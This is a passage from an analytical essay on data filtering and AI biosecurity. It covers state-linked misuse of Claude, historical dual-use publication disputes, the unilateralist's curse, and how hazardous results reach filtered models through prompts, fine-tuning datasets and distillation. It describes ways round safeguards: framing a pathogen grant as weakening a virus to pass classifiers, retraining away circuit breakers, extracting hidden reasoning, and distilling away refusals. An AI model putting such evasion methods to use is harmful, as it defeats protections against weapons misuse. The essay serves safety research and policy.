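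Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. The classifiers kept this work on Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judges that these models gave mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design. The safeguards probably hindered this researcher somewhat, but the programme continued.

The safeguards did little to stop the other three cases. Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application on viral immune evasion in about an hour, because the proposal was framed around weakening a virus. The two toxin projects went largely unhindered because Anthropic had designed its classifier to keep novices away from known weapons, and these users were experts working on new compounds. Gounder (2026) overstates what the safeguards did in the newsletter article *Anthropic report*, which describes the company as blocking all five chats.

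Gounder also quotes outside experts who warn against reading too much into the cases. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, says it is impossible to tell whether any of the work was connected to a state weapons programme. People who hid their identities could have been working on a secret project, but they could also have been scientists who wanted the same tools as colleagues in other countries. In a 30-day sweep of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, Anthropic found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The company takes the five cases as evidence of significant dual-use research by state actors of concern, and "not of the imminence of biological threats".

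*How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) cites a survey in which more than 100 national security experts named AI's help to people with little skill as its chief threat. The people in Anthropic's cases already had considerable skill, and most probably had laboratories. This is weak evidence that novices aren't trying, because Anthropic chose the most notable cases and may stop many novices early. But it does support the view that professionals, whom a filter hinders least, are likely to derive a hazardous result first.

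### What derivers have done with their results

Physicists faced the question of release in early 1939, when several groups suspected that a uranium nucleus gives off neutrons as it splits, which could split more nuclei and start a chain reaction. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, asked colleagues not to publish their measurements so that Germany would not learn of them. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published a first paper in March anyway. When Szilard's circle asked again, the group answered that the proposal was reasonable but came too late, because related American work had already reached the press. The Americans then released papers they had been holding back, and in late April the Paris group published an estimate of the number of neutrons. Within days, German physicists wrote to their government about the possible uses of fission, including explosives.

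Later users mainly gained a reason to start. Several governments learned from the papers that a chain reaction was plausible, but building a weapon still took years of work and an enormous industry.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes how Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who also made the same observation in 1939, at first vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he decided that Germany was probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which helped to start the British project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

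In the Nth Country Experiment of the 1960s, the American weapons laboratory at Livermore asked a few physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience to design a nuclear weapon from unclassified sources alone. They needed about three person-years, spread over two and a half years, and the laboratory's experts apparently judged their design credible. The physicists were in much the same position as the user of a filtered model, since the open literature lacked the answer but supplied plenty of groundwork. The laboratory kept the design secret, and the government released only a heavily redacted summary decades later, so outsiders learned that a small team could produce a credible design but not how. The design was still far from a weapon, because the exercise left out the difficult task of obtaining the nuclear material.

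In 1979, the US government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The journalist Howard Morland had pieced the mechanism together from unclassified sources and interviews. According to Bostrom and colleagues, the magazine's staff thought nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War by keeping policy in the hands of a security elite. A court blocked the article in March, but the government dropped its case in September because a newspaper in the same city had printed a letter from someone else who had worked out much the same thing. The magazine then published the article. There is no public evidence that any country built a hydrogen bomb because of it, and any that tried would still have needed a large weapons programme.

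Two groups also reached the same conclusion independently in the dispute over H5N1 bird flu. In September 2011 the virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his Dutch laboratory had made the virus contagious between mammals. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, working in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had got a similar result from a different experiment. Lewis and colleagues describe how an American advisory board recommended against publishing the papers and influenza researchers declared a moratorium. The board dropped its objection to revised versions in March 2012, and both papers were out by June. They gave scientists who monitor bird flu a list of changes to look for, but critics feared they also gave a significant shortcut to anyone who wanted to make a dangerous strain. The public dispute had drawn attention to the work well before either paper appeared.

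In 2013, researchers who believed they had found a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins couldn't neutralise asked a journal to publish their papers without the genetic sequence. The journal agreed. Withholding the sequence made it harder for other groups to work on a treatment or check the claim, which delayed the discovery that the toxin was much less dangerous than it seemed. When other laboratories obtained the bacterium, they found that the toxin resembled two known types and that an existing antitoxin did neutralise it. Researchers have since published the sequence.

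In January 2018 a team at the University of Alberta published its synthesis of horsepox, a relative of smallpox that scientists think no longer exists in nature. The team hoped to develop a safer smallpox vaccine. Biosecurity scholars, including Koblentz, objected that the work also made it easier to recreate smallpox. Two leading journals had already rejected the paper, but a third published it after its committee on dual-use research judged that the benefits outweighed the risks. The lead scientist, David Evans, argued that the work mainly proved what experts already thought possible. Publication gave later vaccine researchers a starting point and showed everyone else that the approach worked.

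In the most recent case, in 2022, a small American drug-discovery company reported that its AI software, when set to seek toxicity instead of avoiding it, had proposed 40,000 potentially lethal molecules in under six hours. The researchers had done this for a conference on new threats. They described the exercise but withheld the list of molecules. They made none of them, so the toxicity was only predicted. The number was widely repeated, and four years later it was in the headline of MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日*, a Japanese article about AI and biological weapons. Even without the list, any group with similar software and expertise now knew that the exercise was worth trying.

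In most of these cases, the scientists who had the result wanted to publish it, and the objections came from outside. The scientists had professional reasons to publish. Lewis and colleagues note that universities seldom give tenure for papers that researchers choose not to publish, and that funders increasingly require data to be public. Many scientists also believed, with some justification, that publication would help defenders. The mousepox paper, for instance, prompted work on drugs against smallpox. No attacker in this record made a result public.

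### Why the most optimistic actor decides

Even if every actor is trying to do good, a group tends to release too much, which Bostrom and colleagues call the unilateralist's curse. In one of their examples, many people in nineteenth-century Australia could have introduced wild rabbits, and almost none did. But in 1859 a wealthy grazier named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two from England for hunting, thinking they could do little harm. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. It made no difference how many others had decided against introducing rabbits, because it took only one person to do it.

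The same reasoning applies to publishing a result. Suppose release would do more harm than good, so its true value is negative. Each capable actor estimates that value with some random error and releases the result if their estimate is positive. Even if the average estimate is quite accurate, the result will be released if the highest estimate is positive. The highest estimate tends to be too high, and more so as the number of actors grows. Auctions have a similar problem, called the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

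Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the true value of release is −1. Each actor then has about a 16% chance of wrongly judging release to be beneficial. The chance that at least one actor makes this mistake is about 50% with four actors and 82% with ten. This is the same calculation used earlier for the chance of at least one release, except that the 16% now comes from honest error.

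Applying the same model to more harmful results, and to the 2 and 300 capable actors of the invented example, gives these chances of a release:

| Capable actors | True value −1 | True value −2 | True value −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 29% | 4.5% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 58% | 11% | 0.7% |
| 300 | over 99.99% | 99.9% | 33% |

If a result is plainly terrible, a group of two well-meaning actors will almost never release it, while a group of 300 will do so a third of the time. In that case, a filter that cuts the number of capable actors from 300 to 2 would remove nearly all the risk from honest misjudgement. The filter helps less when the harm is moderate or hard to see, since even two actors release the result 29% of the time when its true value is −1. The disputes over H5N1 and horsepox look more like this case, because informed people disagreed about whether publication was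 harmful.

The exact percentages depend on the assumption that errors follow a bell curve, which makes very large errors rare. Real people may make such errors more often, and some will want to cause harm. The model also assumes that errors are independent, which is as doubtful here as in the earlier example.

In principle, careful actors could correct for the unilateralist's curse without talking to one another. Each would ask how valuable the result would probably be if everyone else had judged release unwise. In one version of the model, Bostrom and colleagues find that each of four actors should release only if its own estimate exceeds 1, instead of 0. They propose a general principle of conformity, under which people in this position should act alone less often.

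The main objection to such a principle is historical. Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is "not at all clear" that following it would have improved the past, since dissidents and mavericks started much of what people now regard as progress. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with the same access would presumably have opposed the leak. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* builds on this concession to argue that unilateral action has mostly done good.

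Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of unilateral action better than its failures, and that earlier societies may have been so deferential that a push towards acting alone was useful. Scientists now win prizes for being first, so that deference may be gone. The reply is plausible, though hard to test. But even if most unilateral acts were beneficial, a few releases could do more damage than all the others did good, and nobody could take them back.

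### Results that nobody hears about

The historical cases can't supply a figure for p, the chance that an actor who derives a result releases it. Five of the eight results above were published because the people behind them wanted to publish them, but these cases are famous because somebody published or argued about publishing. A scientist who finds something alarming and drops it leaves no record. Lewis and colleagues mention stories of researchers who threw out their virus stocks after a surprising and potentially hazardous result. Rotblat's first decision would also have left no record if he had kept to it, and Bostrom and colleagues think it plausible that other physicists did the same. The known cases therefore overstate how often scientists release what they find, perhaps by a lot.

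States can be even more secretive. Anthropic notes that Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive work. If a government derives a hazardous result first, it has good reason to keep it from rivals, and filtering commercial models makes little difference.

Secrecy also fails in ways that tend to stay hidden, though, such as theft and private sharing. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the wartime American bomb project, passed its designs to the Soviet Union for years before anyone caught him, and the first Soviet bomb closely followed an American one. Ceasing to publish can also reveal that secret work is under way. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on fission had disappeared from American and British journals, and he wrote to Stalin that the Allies must be working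 on a bomb.

Attackers who derive a result themselves often have little reason to publish it, since publication warns defenders and helps competitors. Computer crime is a partial exception. In November 2025, Anthropic described a suspected state-sponsored group that used AI to carry out attacks with little human direction. By September 2026, less than a year later, it had seen the same method among every class of attacker it investigated, including lone individuals. Public software also reproduced much of the necessary machinery, giving lone users something ready to run. Independent invention and better models may explain this spread as much as copying does.

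## How does a published result reach people and models that were meant to lack it?

Suppose someone has derived a hazardous result and posted it on a public website. People can read the post. They can also paste it into a model's prompt or let a model find it with a search tool. Developers may collect it with other web text and train later models on it. Someone may also add it to a dataset of similar texts and train a downloaded model on that dataset. A pretraining filter can directly block only one of these four routes, the collection of web text to train new models, though it has some effect on the others.

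### Reading the post

Filtering doesn't stop a person from reading the post. O'Brien and colleagues therefore play down the danger of models with search tools. If such a model can find the text, a person could have found it with the same tool, so the model probably adds little.

Filtering can help keep an obscure post obscure, though. People don't search for a result they have never heard of, but a model trained on the post might include the result in its answer to a broader question. Publicity ends this protection. Once the H5N1 experiments became a public dispute, for instance, anyone interested knew what to look for.

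### Giving the post to a filtered model

A model draws on its weights, which training has fixed, and on the text it receives with each request. That text includes the user's question, any pasted documents and any search results. Filtering affects only the weights. A model trained without any number theory can still read 83 and 97 off the postcard and repeat them.

O'Brien and colleagues measured this in-context use with 1,000 multiple-choice questions, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote from 1,000 abstracts of the biology papers they were trying to filter out. Each question had to have a single answer that experts would already know, and had to be hard for non-experts without the abstract but trivial with it. The models answered the questions once from memory (closed-book) and once with the relevant abstract in the prompt (open-book).

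The filtered models scored close to chance on the closed-book version, but almost as well as the unfiltered model when they were given the abstract. O'Brien and colleagues published the scores as a chart without printed percentages, so the exact size of the remaining gap is uncertain. They suggest the gap exists because a model does best when it can combine stored knowledge with the supplied text.

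The test made in-context use as easy as possible. Every abstract contained the answer, nobody had to find it, and no irrelevant or contradictory text came with it. The result shows that filtering doesn't stop a model from using an answer stated in its context. A real user might want the model to adapt a procedure or spot a mistake in it, and a model without the background might do that badly. If so, the reuse cost r would stay higher for users of filtered models than the open-book scores suggest.

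Circuit breaking, a safeguard added after pretraining, did reduce the open-book scores. Filtered models with circuit breaking often failed to give the answer even when the supplied abstract stated it. In an open-weight model, though, the safeguard lasts only until someone trains the model further. None of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tested held against an attack that combined further training with supplied text.

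The provider of a hosted model can also screen prompts for a newly posted result as soon as it learns of the result, without retraining the model.

A search tool makes a published result easier to reach because the user no longer has to find the text. Search also works well for new and obscure results, since a search engine needs only one copy of a page to find it, while a model usually needs many mentions of a fact to learn it. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites earlier work in which models failed to recall unpopular facts from memory but retrieval succeeded.

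### Would a filter catch a new result?

The post may also end up in the training data of later models. A filter is more likely to catch it if it closely resembles the documents the developer used to build the filter. O'Brien and colleagues, for example, used a list of 6,178 keywords, chosen because they were typical of known papers on the unwanted subject.

A new result in an established field would usually use that vocabulary, so the list would flag it. The list is more likely to miss a result that takes an unexpected approach, uses newly coined terms or consists mainly of numbers or code. The postcard is an extreme case, since a list of terms from every book on factoring would let through a page containing only "83 × 97".

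In testing, the list flagged 98% of documents on the unwanted subject, but this is weak evidence of how well it would work on new kinds of text. Most of those documents were scientific papers from the same collection that supplied the terms, or rewritten versions of them. The rest were web pages that the list had already flagged, so the test couldn't count the pages the list missed. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that relevant knowledge could appear in lecture transcripts, news articles or exam questions, and they trained their classifier on papers rewritten in those styles. But the classifier only reviewed documents that the list had flagged, so it couldn't catch any that the list missed.

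### Is one post enough?

If a filter misses the post, the next model may still not learn the result from it, because models retain rare facts poorly. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that models often need disproportionately more data to learn rare facts than common ones.

Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, measured how many times a fact must appear in the training data for a model to learn it. They invented 2,048 facts, such as that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles. Because the facts were fictional, they knew exactly how often each one appeared. They mixed short documents stating the facts in varied words into about 7 billion tokens of ordinary text, trained models with 360 million parameters on the mixture, and then tested the models with multiple-choice questions.

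The models scored around chance on facts that had not appeared in their training text. Accuracy rose quickly over roughly the first 300 mentions and levelled off at around 1,000. At about 20 tokens each, 300 mentions make up less than a millionth of the training text. The experiment doesn't show whether the number of mentions or their share of the text matters more. In a collection of 10 trillion tokens, 300 mentions would still be enough if the number matters, but the same effect would take about 400,000 if the share does.

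One difficulty is that models forget during training. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes an earlier experiment with fictional facts in which each mention slightly raised the probability the model assigned to the fact, and the gain decayed unless the fact came up again. A model may also be unable to make much use of what it retains. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes training a 4-billion-parameter model on one fact after another. In 54 cases the model eventually failed every question about an earlier fact, although the sentence stating that fact had typically kept 69% of its initial gain in likelihood.

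A single post is therefore very unlikely to teach a result to a model of this size. However, *FictionalQA* (2025) notes that studies consistently find that larger models memorise more of their training data and need fewer repetitions to do so.

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, put the effects of size and frequency into one formula. They asked 38 models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from subjects with millions of publications to ones with fewer than 50, and checked whether the references were real. The quality of recall, on a scale from 0 to 1, followed

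quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

Here P is the number of parameters, S is the number of publications on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the score between 0 and 1. The other letters are constants fitted to the data. The formula explained 60% of the variation across 16 models from four families.

In a simpler straight-line fit, a tenfold increase in parameters raised the score by about 0.22 within the Llama family of models, while a tenfold increase in publications raised it by only 0.08 across all four families. Together, these figures suggest that making a model ten times as large improves recall about as much as having several hundred times more literature. The comparison is rough, because more papers on a topic mostly add new facts instead of repeating old ones. But it suggests that rarity does less to keep larger models from recalling a fact. Kimi K3.1 Pro is 400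 times as large as the largest model that Gaber and colleagues trained, so it may need far fewer than 300 mentions to learn a fact.

An important result also usually spreads beyond the original post, through news reports and forum discussions. Many developers delete duplicate documents before training, but this leaves paraphrases in place, and Gaber and colleagues' models learned the invented facts from paraphrases. Most people who discuss a result repeat the headline without the details, so a later model may learn that the result exists and who found it long before it learns a complicated procedure, which consists of many separate facts.

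Translations contribute little. When Gaber and colleagues trained a model on English and Arabic, a mention of a fact in one language helped the model answer questions in the other only about 1% as much as a mention in the question's own language. In a 7-billion-parameter model this rose to about 6%. The main obstacle seems to be that the languages use different tokens, since almost no knowledge transferred even between two copies of English with separate sets of tokens. Formulas and program code look the same in every language, so they would probably carry over better.

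### Results a model can nearly work out

In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) distinguish arbitrary facts, which nobody could infer from anything else (such as Cultramive's bicycles), from systematic facts, which follow from rules (such as which of two decimals is larger). They place scientific discoveries between the two, because existing data make some candidates more plausible than others without settling which are true. A capable model might therefore learn a result from very few mentions if it could nearly work it out for itself.

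Uzunoglu and colleagues also found that facts seen only once matter collectively. They start from the statistical rule that if many facts in a sample occur only once, many others are probably missing from it. A model whose probabilities match the world should then give a similar share of its probability to statements absent from its training data. Some of those statements will be true, which makes them discoveries, and others will be false.

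Let μ be the share of training documents whose fact occurs only once. If we ignore sampling error and assume that the model is well calibrated, the expected probability of a discovery lies between

α(1 − ρ)μ and βμ

Here α and β are the lowest and highest chances that a plausible new statement is true, and ρ is the share of the model's probability for new statements that goes to implausible ones. If μ is 20%, α is 10%, β is 50% and ρ is 50%, then between 1% and 10% of what the model generates should be discoveries.

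The researchers tested this by training open-weight models on data about materials and gene regulation, varying how many facts occurred only once. They counted it as a discovery when a model exactly reproduced a result published after the model's original training data ended. Models trained on more facts that occurred only once made more discoveries.

One more post would hardly change μ, but a filter that removes a specialist literature removes many one-off facts, so it should also make undiscovered results in that subject harder to derive. This is indirect evidence that k can be substantial. It also suggests that follow-up papers the filter misses could gradually lower k, even if the model can't recall any one of them. One-off facts from another science also helped, as long as the training data included some text on the subject itself, so a filter wouldn't remove the whole effect.

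### Repairing the filter

Missed documents can do more harm when the unwanted knowledge is a general skill. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tried to keep Spanish out of a small model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. Filtering became much less effective when it missed even a few of the Spanish stories. Every Spanish story teaches some of the same grammar and vocabulary, whereas a newly derived result may appear in only one document.

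A proposed training method tolerates labelling mistakes better. The developer reserves a small part of the model for the unwanted subject. Documents labelled with that subject change only the reserved part during training, and afterwards the developer sets that part to zero. Documents that the labelling missed can change the whole model, but in practice they mostly changed the reserved part too, so deleting it removed much of what the model had learned from them. On Wikipedia text, with biology as the unwanted subject, the method slowed the learning of general knowledge by 6%.

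This could help with new results that no filter yet covers, if they are similar enough to the known subject to end up in the reserved part of the model. Shilov and colleagues tested models with only up to 254 million parameters, but less unwanted knowledge leaked into the rest of the model as they increased its size from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

Developers can also update the filter after learning of a new result. They can add the result's vocabulary to the keyword list, retrain the classifier and search the next model's training data again. Some plan to make their filters more specific anyway. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual content and personal data from Beam's training data, and says that future filtering will include detection tailored to individual harms.

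Updating a filter doesn't change weights that people have already downloaded. This matters less for models trained before the post, because their training data couldn't have contained the result. Models are at risk if their developers collected data after the post appeared but before updating the filter. If one of those models learned the result and its developer released the weights, nobody can remove the result from every copy.

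A new result can make older weights more dangerous by showing how to misuse background material that the developer left in the training data because it looked harmless. The developer can remove that material from the next model's data, but people who kept the old weights still have a model trained on it.

### Turning text into a dataset

Someone who has the posted result can put it in a model's prompt without training the model on it. Further training is more useful for restoring the broad background knowledge that a filter removed, and that takes a large collection of documents.

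O'Brien and colleagues think collecting good training text may be the attacker's bottleneck, since WMDP cost more than $200,000 to make. Some of that money paid for writing exam questions, which an attacker wouldn't need, but they estimate that collecting the text could still cost tens of thousands of dollars and take a lot of expert work. They concede that nobody understands well how the effort spent on such a dataset relates to its effectiveness.

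A dataset also has to be paid for only once. The attacks on the models in *Deep Ignorance* used text that WMDP's makers had already paid $200,000 for. They share the documents with people who register, so the researchers didn't have to pay that amount again. Suppose a hazardous dataset costs $50,000 to build and 100 people want one. If each builds it separately, they spend $5 million altogether, but if the first person shares it, the other 99 pay only for a modest amount of computing.

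Sharing a dataset could do more harm than sharing a result. A posted result ends the filter's protection only for that result, while a good dataset lowers k for the whole subject, including results nobody has derived yet. Someone could also train an open-weight model on the dataset and share the new weights, so later users wouldn't need the dataset or the computing power to train on it.

Even a shared dataset may not restore everything the filter removed. In the attack by O'Brien and colleagues, the attacker had the full set of papers, including the sources of the exam questions, and the filtered models still didn't catch up with the unfiltered one. Developers may be able to widen this gap. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, found that restoring medical knowledge took more than 20 times as much medical text after active suppression during pretraining as after filtering alone.

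Teaching a model false information was less successful. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude rewrite the biology papers with errors, some subtle and some glaring, and added the results to the last stage of training. This did not convincingly improve on filtering alone, and it often raised scores on the hazard tests. The researchers suspect that text that merely sounded like biology helped the models guess.

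They don't claim that filtering can withstand unlimited training on good text, and hope only that it will be enough against "data-scarce actors". Each time a dataset becomes public, fewer people are short of data.

Developers who filter also produce a dataset of this kind. The keyword list in *Deep Ignorance* removed about 35 million of roughly 410 million documents from the main body of training text. Most of these were probably harmless, but together they contained much of what an attacker would want to put back into a model. O'Brien and colleagues released their models and code but withheld the removed documents as a precaution. A developer that keeps the removed documents has to protect them from theft, as it protects the weights of an unfiltered model.

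### Restricted documents for vetted users

Filtered models can use text supplied to them, which is a weakness when anyone can supply it but useful to a provider that hosts the model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving everyone the same filtered model and letting it consult a database of restricted documents only when it is working for a trusted user. A vaccine researcher could then get help with specialist virology papers that the model wouldn't consult for an anonymous user. The provider could add or withdraw a document at any time without retraining the model.

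Rathi and Radford suggest offering two models instead, a filtered one for the public and a fully capable one for vetted users. The developer wouldn't have to train the second from scratch, because it could train the filtered model on the removed material fairly efficiently. They expect that doing the same would still be quite expensive for an adversary, who may have neither the removed documents nor the developer's computing power.

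A fully capable model would probably serve experts slightly better than a filtered model with a database, given the small gap that remained in the open-book test. But its weights would contain the restricted knowledge, so anyone who stole them would get all of it. If the knowledge were kept in a database instead, stealing the weights alone would yield only a filtered model. A thief who took the database, however, would have documents that people can read directly or use with any model.

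Both arrangements depend on knowing who the user is. A provider may vet one customer and end up serving many others, as the reseller in Anthropic's biology cases showed. Vetted users can also copy what they receive, so each is another capable actor, as in the invented example, with some chance p of releasing the material. Once a result is public, an unvetted user can paste it into the filtered model's prompt, and the provider has to rely on screening to prevent this.

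## Does distillation carry a derived result from one model into others?

A result can also spread without a public post if one model's answers become another model's training data, a process called distillation. The developer of a new model (the student) sends a large set of prompts to an existing model (the teacher), collects the answers, discards the poor ones and fine-tunes the student to answer the same way. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), leading developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

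In sequence distillation, the student trains only on the text of the teacher's answers. In logit distillation, it also trains on the probability the teacher gave to each possible next token. If a teacher completes "My favourite animal is the" with "dog", the text contains only that word. The probabilities, which might be 40% for "dog", 35% for "cat" and 2% for "owl", reveal much more about the teacher. Anyone who has the weights can compute these probabilities, but outsiders using a hosted model mostly get text. LawAI, a legal research group, points out that even companies that distil on a huge scale receive the kind of output a legitimate user could get.

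A teacher model can pass on a fact by stating it, a skill by showing it in thousands of answers, and sometimes a trait that nobody can see in its text. If the teacher states a hazardous result outright, its answers work like any other training text, and they can make up for the result's rarity on the web. Gaber and colleagues' small models needed about 300 mentions to learn an invented fact, and a teacher can write 300 paraphrases in minutes on request.

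### Exam answers the student never saw

It is less obvious whether a fact can pass to the student when the teacher never states it. Mansurov, Sakip and Aji (2024) tested this in *Data Laundering*, using exam answers as a harmless stand-in. They trained a teacher on the questions and answers of GPQA Diamond, the science exam mentioned earlier, until it scored 95%. They then trained a student to imitate the teacher's probabilities on 20,000 questions from a different exam, in medicine. The student was a two-layer version of BERT, an early and very small language model, and it saw no GPQA questions during training.

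The student scored 74% on GPQA. The same small model scored 26%, about chance, when it trained on other exam questions without a teacher. OpenAI's o1, one of the strongest models at the time, scored 77%.

The medical content mattered less than one might expect. The student still scored 57% on GPQA when every answer option in the medical questions was replaced with random characters. The knowledge also survived repeated copying. In one experiment, where each student taught the next, the fifth student still scored 72%. The fifth student scored only 54% when the students learned partly from the medical exam's own answer key.

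These results show that a student model can learn exam answers without seeing the exam. Every test was multiple-choice, so they don't show that the student could produce the answers without options to choose from. Training the student also required the teacher's probabilities, which outsiders seldom get. The effect was much weaker in a more modern model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, which reached only 39%. The main scores are averages of three runs, but most of the other experiments, including the one on repeated copying, used a single run.

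A follow-up study, *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026), tested whether text alone would be enough. It used teachers from the open-weight Qwen and Gemma families, and students of the same size or smaller. After a teacher was trained on GPQA questions, it answered 3,000 ordinary questions or wrote 3,000 sequences of numbers. Four students' average score on GPQA Diamond rose from 26.3% to 31.1% after training on the ordinary answers, and to 29.4% after training on the numbers.

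These gains amount to a small number of questions, because GPQA Diamond has only 198. For the smallest student, the researchers also ran a control with a teacher that had not trained on the exam. Training on that teacher's number sequences also raised the student's score, and training on the exam-trained teacher's sequences led to only three more correct answers. Most of the experiments used a single random seed, so a difference of three questions could easily be chance. When the students trained on ordinary answers instead, the difference was ten questions, which is stronger but still limited evidence.

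The study found a larger effect on ARC-Challenge, a test of school science. The smallest student scored 57% after training on the exam-trained teacher's ordinary answers and 49% in the control. But this teacher had trained on practice questions rather than the test, so it passed on some skill at answering such questions, not the test's answers. The Gemma students already did well on the test, and their scores hardly changed.

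The same researchers also trained teachers to refuse any request that contained a trigger, such as a particular number, and the teachers did so almost every time. Students trained on the teachers' text refused 1.7% of requests containing the trigger, no more than untouched models did, while students that imitated the teachers' probabilities refused up to 85.5%. A derived result is like these refusals in that a teacher normally reveals it only when someone asks about the subject, so training on the teacher's text about other subjects is unlikely to pass on much of it.

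### Skills

Skills pass on more easily, because a teacher model that writes out its reasoning shows students how to solve the problem. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) summarises an OpenAI report in which students learned coding and defensive security work from a teacher. Students trained on the teacher's exact reasoning did better than those trained on summaries of it.

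For this reason, OpenAI hides most of its models' reasoning from users. In its internal tests, attempts to extract hidden reasoning succeeded 54% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time with the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. O'Shei objects that customers need to see the reasoning because it often contains the first sign that an automated process is going wrong.

A student that reasons better can work out more for itself, including results that the teacher never stated. Distilling a skill could therefore make hazardous results easier to derive for everyone who uses the student, even if no hazardous text passes between the models.

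### What the teacher leaves out

Distillation can also pass on a model's lack of knowledge. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a 100-million-parameter model on equal amounts of English and Korean text. They then used unlearning to suppress its Korean, but the model quickly relearned the language when they fine-tuned it on Korean text.

Next they trained a new model, starting from random weights, to imitate the suppressed one. The new model was also bad at Korean, but it relearned the language much more slowly than the suppressed model did. In the best cases it was nearly as slow as a model whose training data had never included Korean. The researchers got similar results when they suppressed multiplication and division and kept addition and subtraction. One of the three unlearning methods worked less well there, apparently because it had damaged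 the suppressed model's addition and subtraction while leaving some of the multiplication and division.

Another of their experiments helps to explain this. They trained the original bilingual model to imitate a model that had never learned Korean. Its outputs became almost identical to the other model's, yet it still relearned Korean quickly, presumably because its weights had kept much of its Korean ability. A student that starts from random weights has no earlier ability to recover and can learn only from the teacher's outputs, which contained hardly any usable Korean.

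Training a new model from scratch takes a lot of computing, so Lee and colleagues also tried a method that needs less. They partly scrambled the suppressed model's weights, then repaired the damage by training it to imitate the unscrambled version. In the language and arithmetic experiments, the strongest setting resisted relearning as well as perfect filtering did, with 60–80% of the computing. They also tried a milder setting on the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma 2, using the WMDP questions on biology and computer security. The suppressed knowledge became harder to restore, but the model lost about five points on a test of general knowledge. Lee and colleagues think this was because they could run only a very short repair.

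A filtered model should therefore be a poor teacher of whatever the filter removed. A model that knows a hazardous subject but refuses to discuss it would mostly teach its student to refuse. Neither protection is complete. For example, if a developer pastes a published result into a filtered teacher's prompt and asks for explanations, a student trained on those explanations can learn the result.

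### Traits that the text doesn't show

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues found that students can also inherit traits not visible in the teacher's text, an effect they named subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes how they told a teacher to act obsessed with cats, for example, and had it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They then trained a student on the numbers alone. Such students sometimes began to name cats as their favourite animal. The effect appeared in several OpenAI models and in Qwen2.5, and other researchers later found it in Gemma 3.

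The usual explanation is that the teacher and student start as copies of the same base model. The teacher's preference slightly changes which numbers it tends to write. When an identical copy learns to write numbers the same way, its weights move in roughly the same direction as the teacher's, so it acquires the preference too.

If so, the effect should be weak or absent between unrelated models, and in most tests it is. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found no transfer in either direction between Qwen and OLMo, another open-weight model. For instance, a Qwen student named dogs 10% of the time before training on numbers from an OLMo teacher that preferred dogs, and 5% of the time afterward.

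*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found some transfer between different models, most of them very small. When the teacher and student shared a base model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference than any control student, and the typical gain among these was 35 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and were trained on their data in different orders, only 19% of students did, and the typical gain was less than one point. However, sharing a base model gave no consistent advantage when students learned from the teacher's probabilities.

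König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, measured the effect for a trait that matters more for safety. They altered teachers to make them less likely to refuse harmful requests, and trained students on the teachers' answers to about 1,000 harmless prompts. Each student shared its teacher's base model. They then calculated

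transfer ratio = (rise in the student's harmful answers) / (rise in the teacher's harmful answers)

The most heavily altered Qwen2.5 teacher complied with 92% of harmful requests, up from 4%. Its student complied with 60%, compared with 6% for a student of the unaltered teacher. The student's increase was 54 percentage points and the teacher's was 88, a ratio of about 0.61. For Llama 2, the ratio was at most 0.32, and it was close to zero until the teacher complied with most harmful requests. These figures come from only 100 test requests, and another AI model judged the answers.

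A student that has lost some of its refusals in this way still lacks whatever a filter kept out of its training data. Unseen transfer of knowledge or ability would matter more here, and *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) showed that some ability can pass this way. The researchers made up an arbitrary rule for turning four numbers into four others, and used 50,000 examples to teach it to a teacher model. The student had the same base model and trained on the teacher's lists of words and answers to ordinary requests, from which the researchers had removed all digits and any words connected with the task.

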